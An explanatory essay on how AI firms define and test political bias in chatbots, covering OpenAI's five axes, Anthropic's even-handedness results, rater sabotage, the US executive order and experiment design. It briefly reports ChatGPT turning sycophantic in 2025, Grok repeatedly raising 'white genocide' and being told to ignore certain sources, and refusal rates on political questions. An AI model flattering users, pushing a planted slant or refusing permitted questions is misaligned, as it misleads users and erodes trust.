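Raters also don't always apply the guide. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who said people had been fired from OpenAI projects for having AI do their work. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Time pressure may contribute. A Guardian report that Casilli reposts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* describes a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

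A few saboteurs would probably make little difference. In the earlier example, raters preferred a refusal to a joke 70% of the time, and with β = 0.5 the trained chatbot refused about 84% of the time. If a tenth of the raters had chosen at random, the preference would fall to 68% and the refusals to 82%. If that tenth had instead reversed every choice, the figures would be 66% and 79%. Contractors who secretly use AI could have a larger effect, because many of them might use the same chatbot and so apply its standard for a good answer.

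### OpenAI's five kinds of political bias

For political bias, OpenAI has published a much more specific definition than anything in the leaked guide. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides it into five axes:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and amplifying the political stance in the user's question.
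- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means emphasizing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one.
- Political refusal means declining a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published behavior guidelines, determines which reasons for refusing are valid. The fourth axis depends on which viewpoints are "legitimate", and xAI left much the same problem to its tutors.

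OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standards scored above zero.

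OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure mainly reflects what people ask about. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) grades answers in pairs. A model receives matching requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. The pair counts as even-handed if the answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

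Anthropic used 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
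| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini did best on the first measure and Llama did worst, but Llama acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini. A company could therefore choose the measure that favors its own model. All six models are from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a chatbot today.

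In the test, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had recently added its own ideals of even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Since early 2024, it had also trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Claude's high scores are therefore unsurprising, but the test can't show whether they came from the training or the prompt.

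When Anthropic repeated some of the grading with other models, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. These figures overstate how reliable the grading is, because most pairs were even-handed and graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree 82% of the time. On that assumption, 92% agreement is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

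Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude rejected such pairs because that answer hadn't done what the user asked. Where the graders differed, they seem to have applied different definitions of even-handedness. Both had the same rubric, so its written definition left this case open.

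### One answer under several definitions

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes defining the neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer includes a fair representation of their view. An answer that satisfies 60% of each side would beat one that satisfies 90% of one side and 40% of the other.

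The table applies three of these definitions to invented answers about a carbon tax. The verdicts come from a literal reading.

| Answer | OpenAI's five axes | Anthropic's even-handedness | Equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sided essay for the tax, which the user requested; the model writes an equally good one against it on request | Passes | Passes | Probably fails, since opponents won't find their view in it |
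| A fair account of both sides that ends "I would support the tax" | Fails as a personal opinion | Probably passes if the model treats both sides' requests this way | Could pass |
| "This is a complex issue and people disagree" | Fails if it amounts to a refusal | Depends on the grader | Probably fails, since neither side's view is there |

The second answer is awkward for Anthropic, which instructs Claude in its guidelines to avoid unsolicited political opinions. A model could score close to 100% on even-handedness by treating both sides' requests with equal care, and still favor the same party whenever somebody asks for its view.

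Other definitions count a model as neutral if its answers resemble the public's opinions. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, an older test that compares models' answers with opinion polls. According to Business Insider, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said in 2025 that models should adapt to the user, including by leaning slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote". By this standard, a chatbot would have to change its answers after an election, even if no fact about the candidates had changed.

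In an independent study, Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors also asked users directly and found that they overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as leaning left, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. These findings don't contradict the companies' results, because people rating a single answer can't see whether the model would have treated the other side equally well. Perceived bias also depends on the rater's own beliefs. A correct answer about climate change may seem slanted to someone who rejects the science, so a company that trained only for perceived neutrality might make its model less accurate.

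### The US government's definition

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one.

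The second principle also tells developers not to encode partisan judgments intentionally unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so compliance depends partly on the developer's motive. Two chatbots could give identical left-leaning answers, one because its developer wrote a rubric that rewards them and the other because it learned them from internet text. Only the first developer would clearly have broken the rule, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's test could distinguish the two chatbots. The order's example of a dogma is also a political choice, which critics could call a bias.

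In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles and gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. The principles cover only what agencies buy, so a company can still offer the public a chatbot that doesn't meet them. Under the order, vendors can show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, but they don't have to publish their instructions to raters.

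### Whether companies should publish their rubrics

Willison (2025) argues for publishing guidelines like Meta's, calling them some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, but finds it understandable that Meta kept this document confidential. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's promises. A critic quoted by TechCrunch demanded that Meta release its revised rules so that parents could see whether it had fixed the problem, but Meta declined to give them to Reuters.

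xAI provides some evidence that openness is useful. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to the chatbot. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. This made it much easier for outsiders to test what particular instructions do, as the Times did later that year. Nobody outside xAI can do the same for the tutors' document, because the model that would have resulted from different instructions doesn't exist.

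Companies rarely explain why they withhold their rubrics, but some reasons are easy to see. One OpenAI document told the people who check contractors' work not to reveal why they suspect someone of using AI, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide. A detailed list of forbidden requests could similarly help users evade a chatbot's rules. Publication can also embarrass a company, as it did Meta, and readers may mistake an example of a barely acceptable answer for one the company recommends.

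The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is strong for instructions on weapons or fraud but weak for those on political bias, since a user who knows what counts as asymmetric coverage can do little harm with that knowledge. Avoiding embarrassment is also a poor reason to keep a rule secret when the public has an interest in it.

Developers also differ in how much of their grading material they publish. OpenAI published its five axes and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, but left out the detailed text for each axis. Anthropic released its grading prompts and test questions as *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025), so anyone can rerun the test or change its definition. However, developers can now train their models on the questions, which would raise scores without necessarily making the models fairer.

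### Separating a guideline's effect from other changes

If a company tells its raters to penalize "woke" answers and its chatbot then moves to the right, the guideline may be the cause, but companies change many other things at the same time. In February 2025, the month of the Business Insider report, xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee for an instruction that made Grok ignore sources saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt and then its underlying model within days, according to PolitiFact.

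The training data may also have changed. Musk asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", though CBS News notes that it is unknown whether xAI used them. Even a company with full access to its records can struggle to find the cause of a change. When ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI listed several changes that might have contributed, in an explanation quoted by Willison.

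A company could measure a guideline's effect by adapting the controlled experiment for classifiers. One group of raters would use the old guidelines and another the new, and the company would train a version of the chatbot on each group's ratings, starting from the same copy of the model saved before preference training. Both versions would need the same system prompt during testing. Graders should not know which version wrote an answer, and they should score every answer under both the old and new definitions of bias. Otherwise the new version could look less biased only because the definition had changed.

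Outsiders can't retrain Grok or ChatGPT, but they can ask the same questions before and after a guideline changes, through an API that lets them set the system prompt. Some questions should cover topics that the new guideline doesn't affect. If xAI dropped its "hard yes" on racism against white people, Grok's answers on that topic should change more than its answers about taxes. If both changed equally, a broader cause, such as a new underlying model, would be more likely.

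Researchers would also need about 400 independent answers from each version to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of right-leaning answers. That is roughly ten times the number of questions in the Times test.
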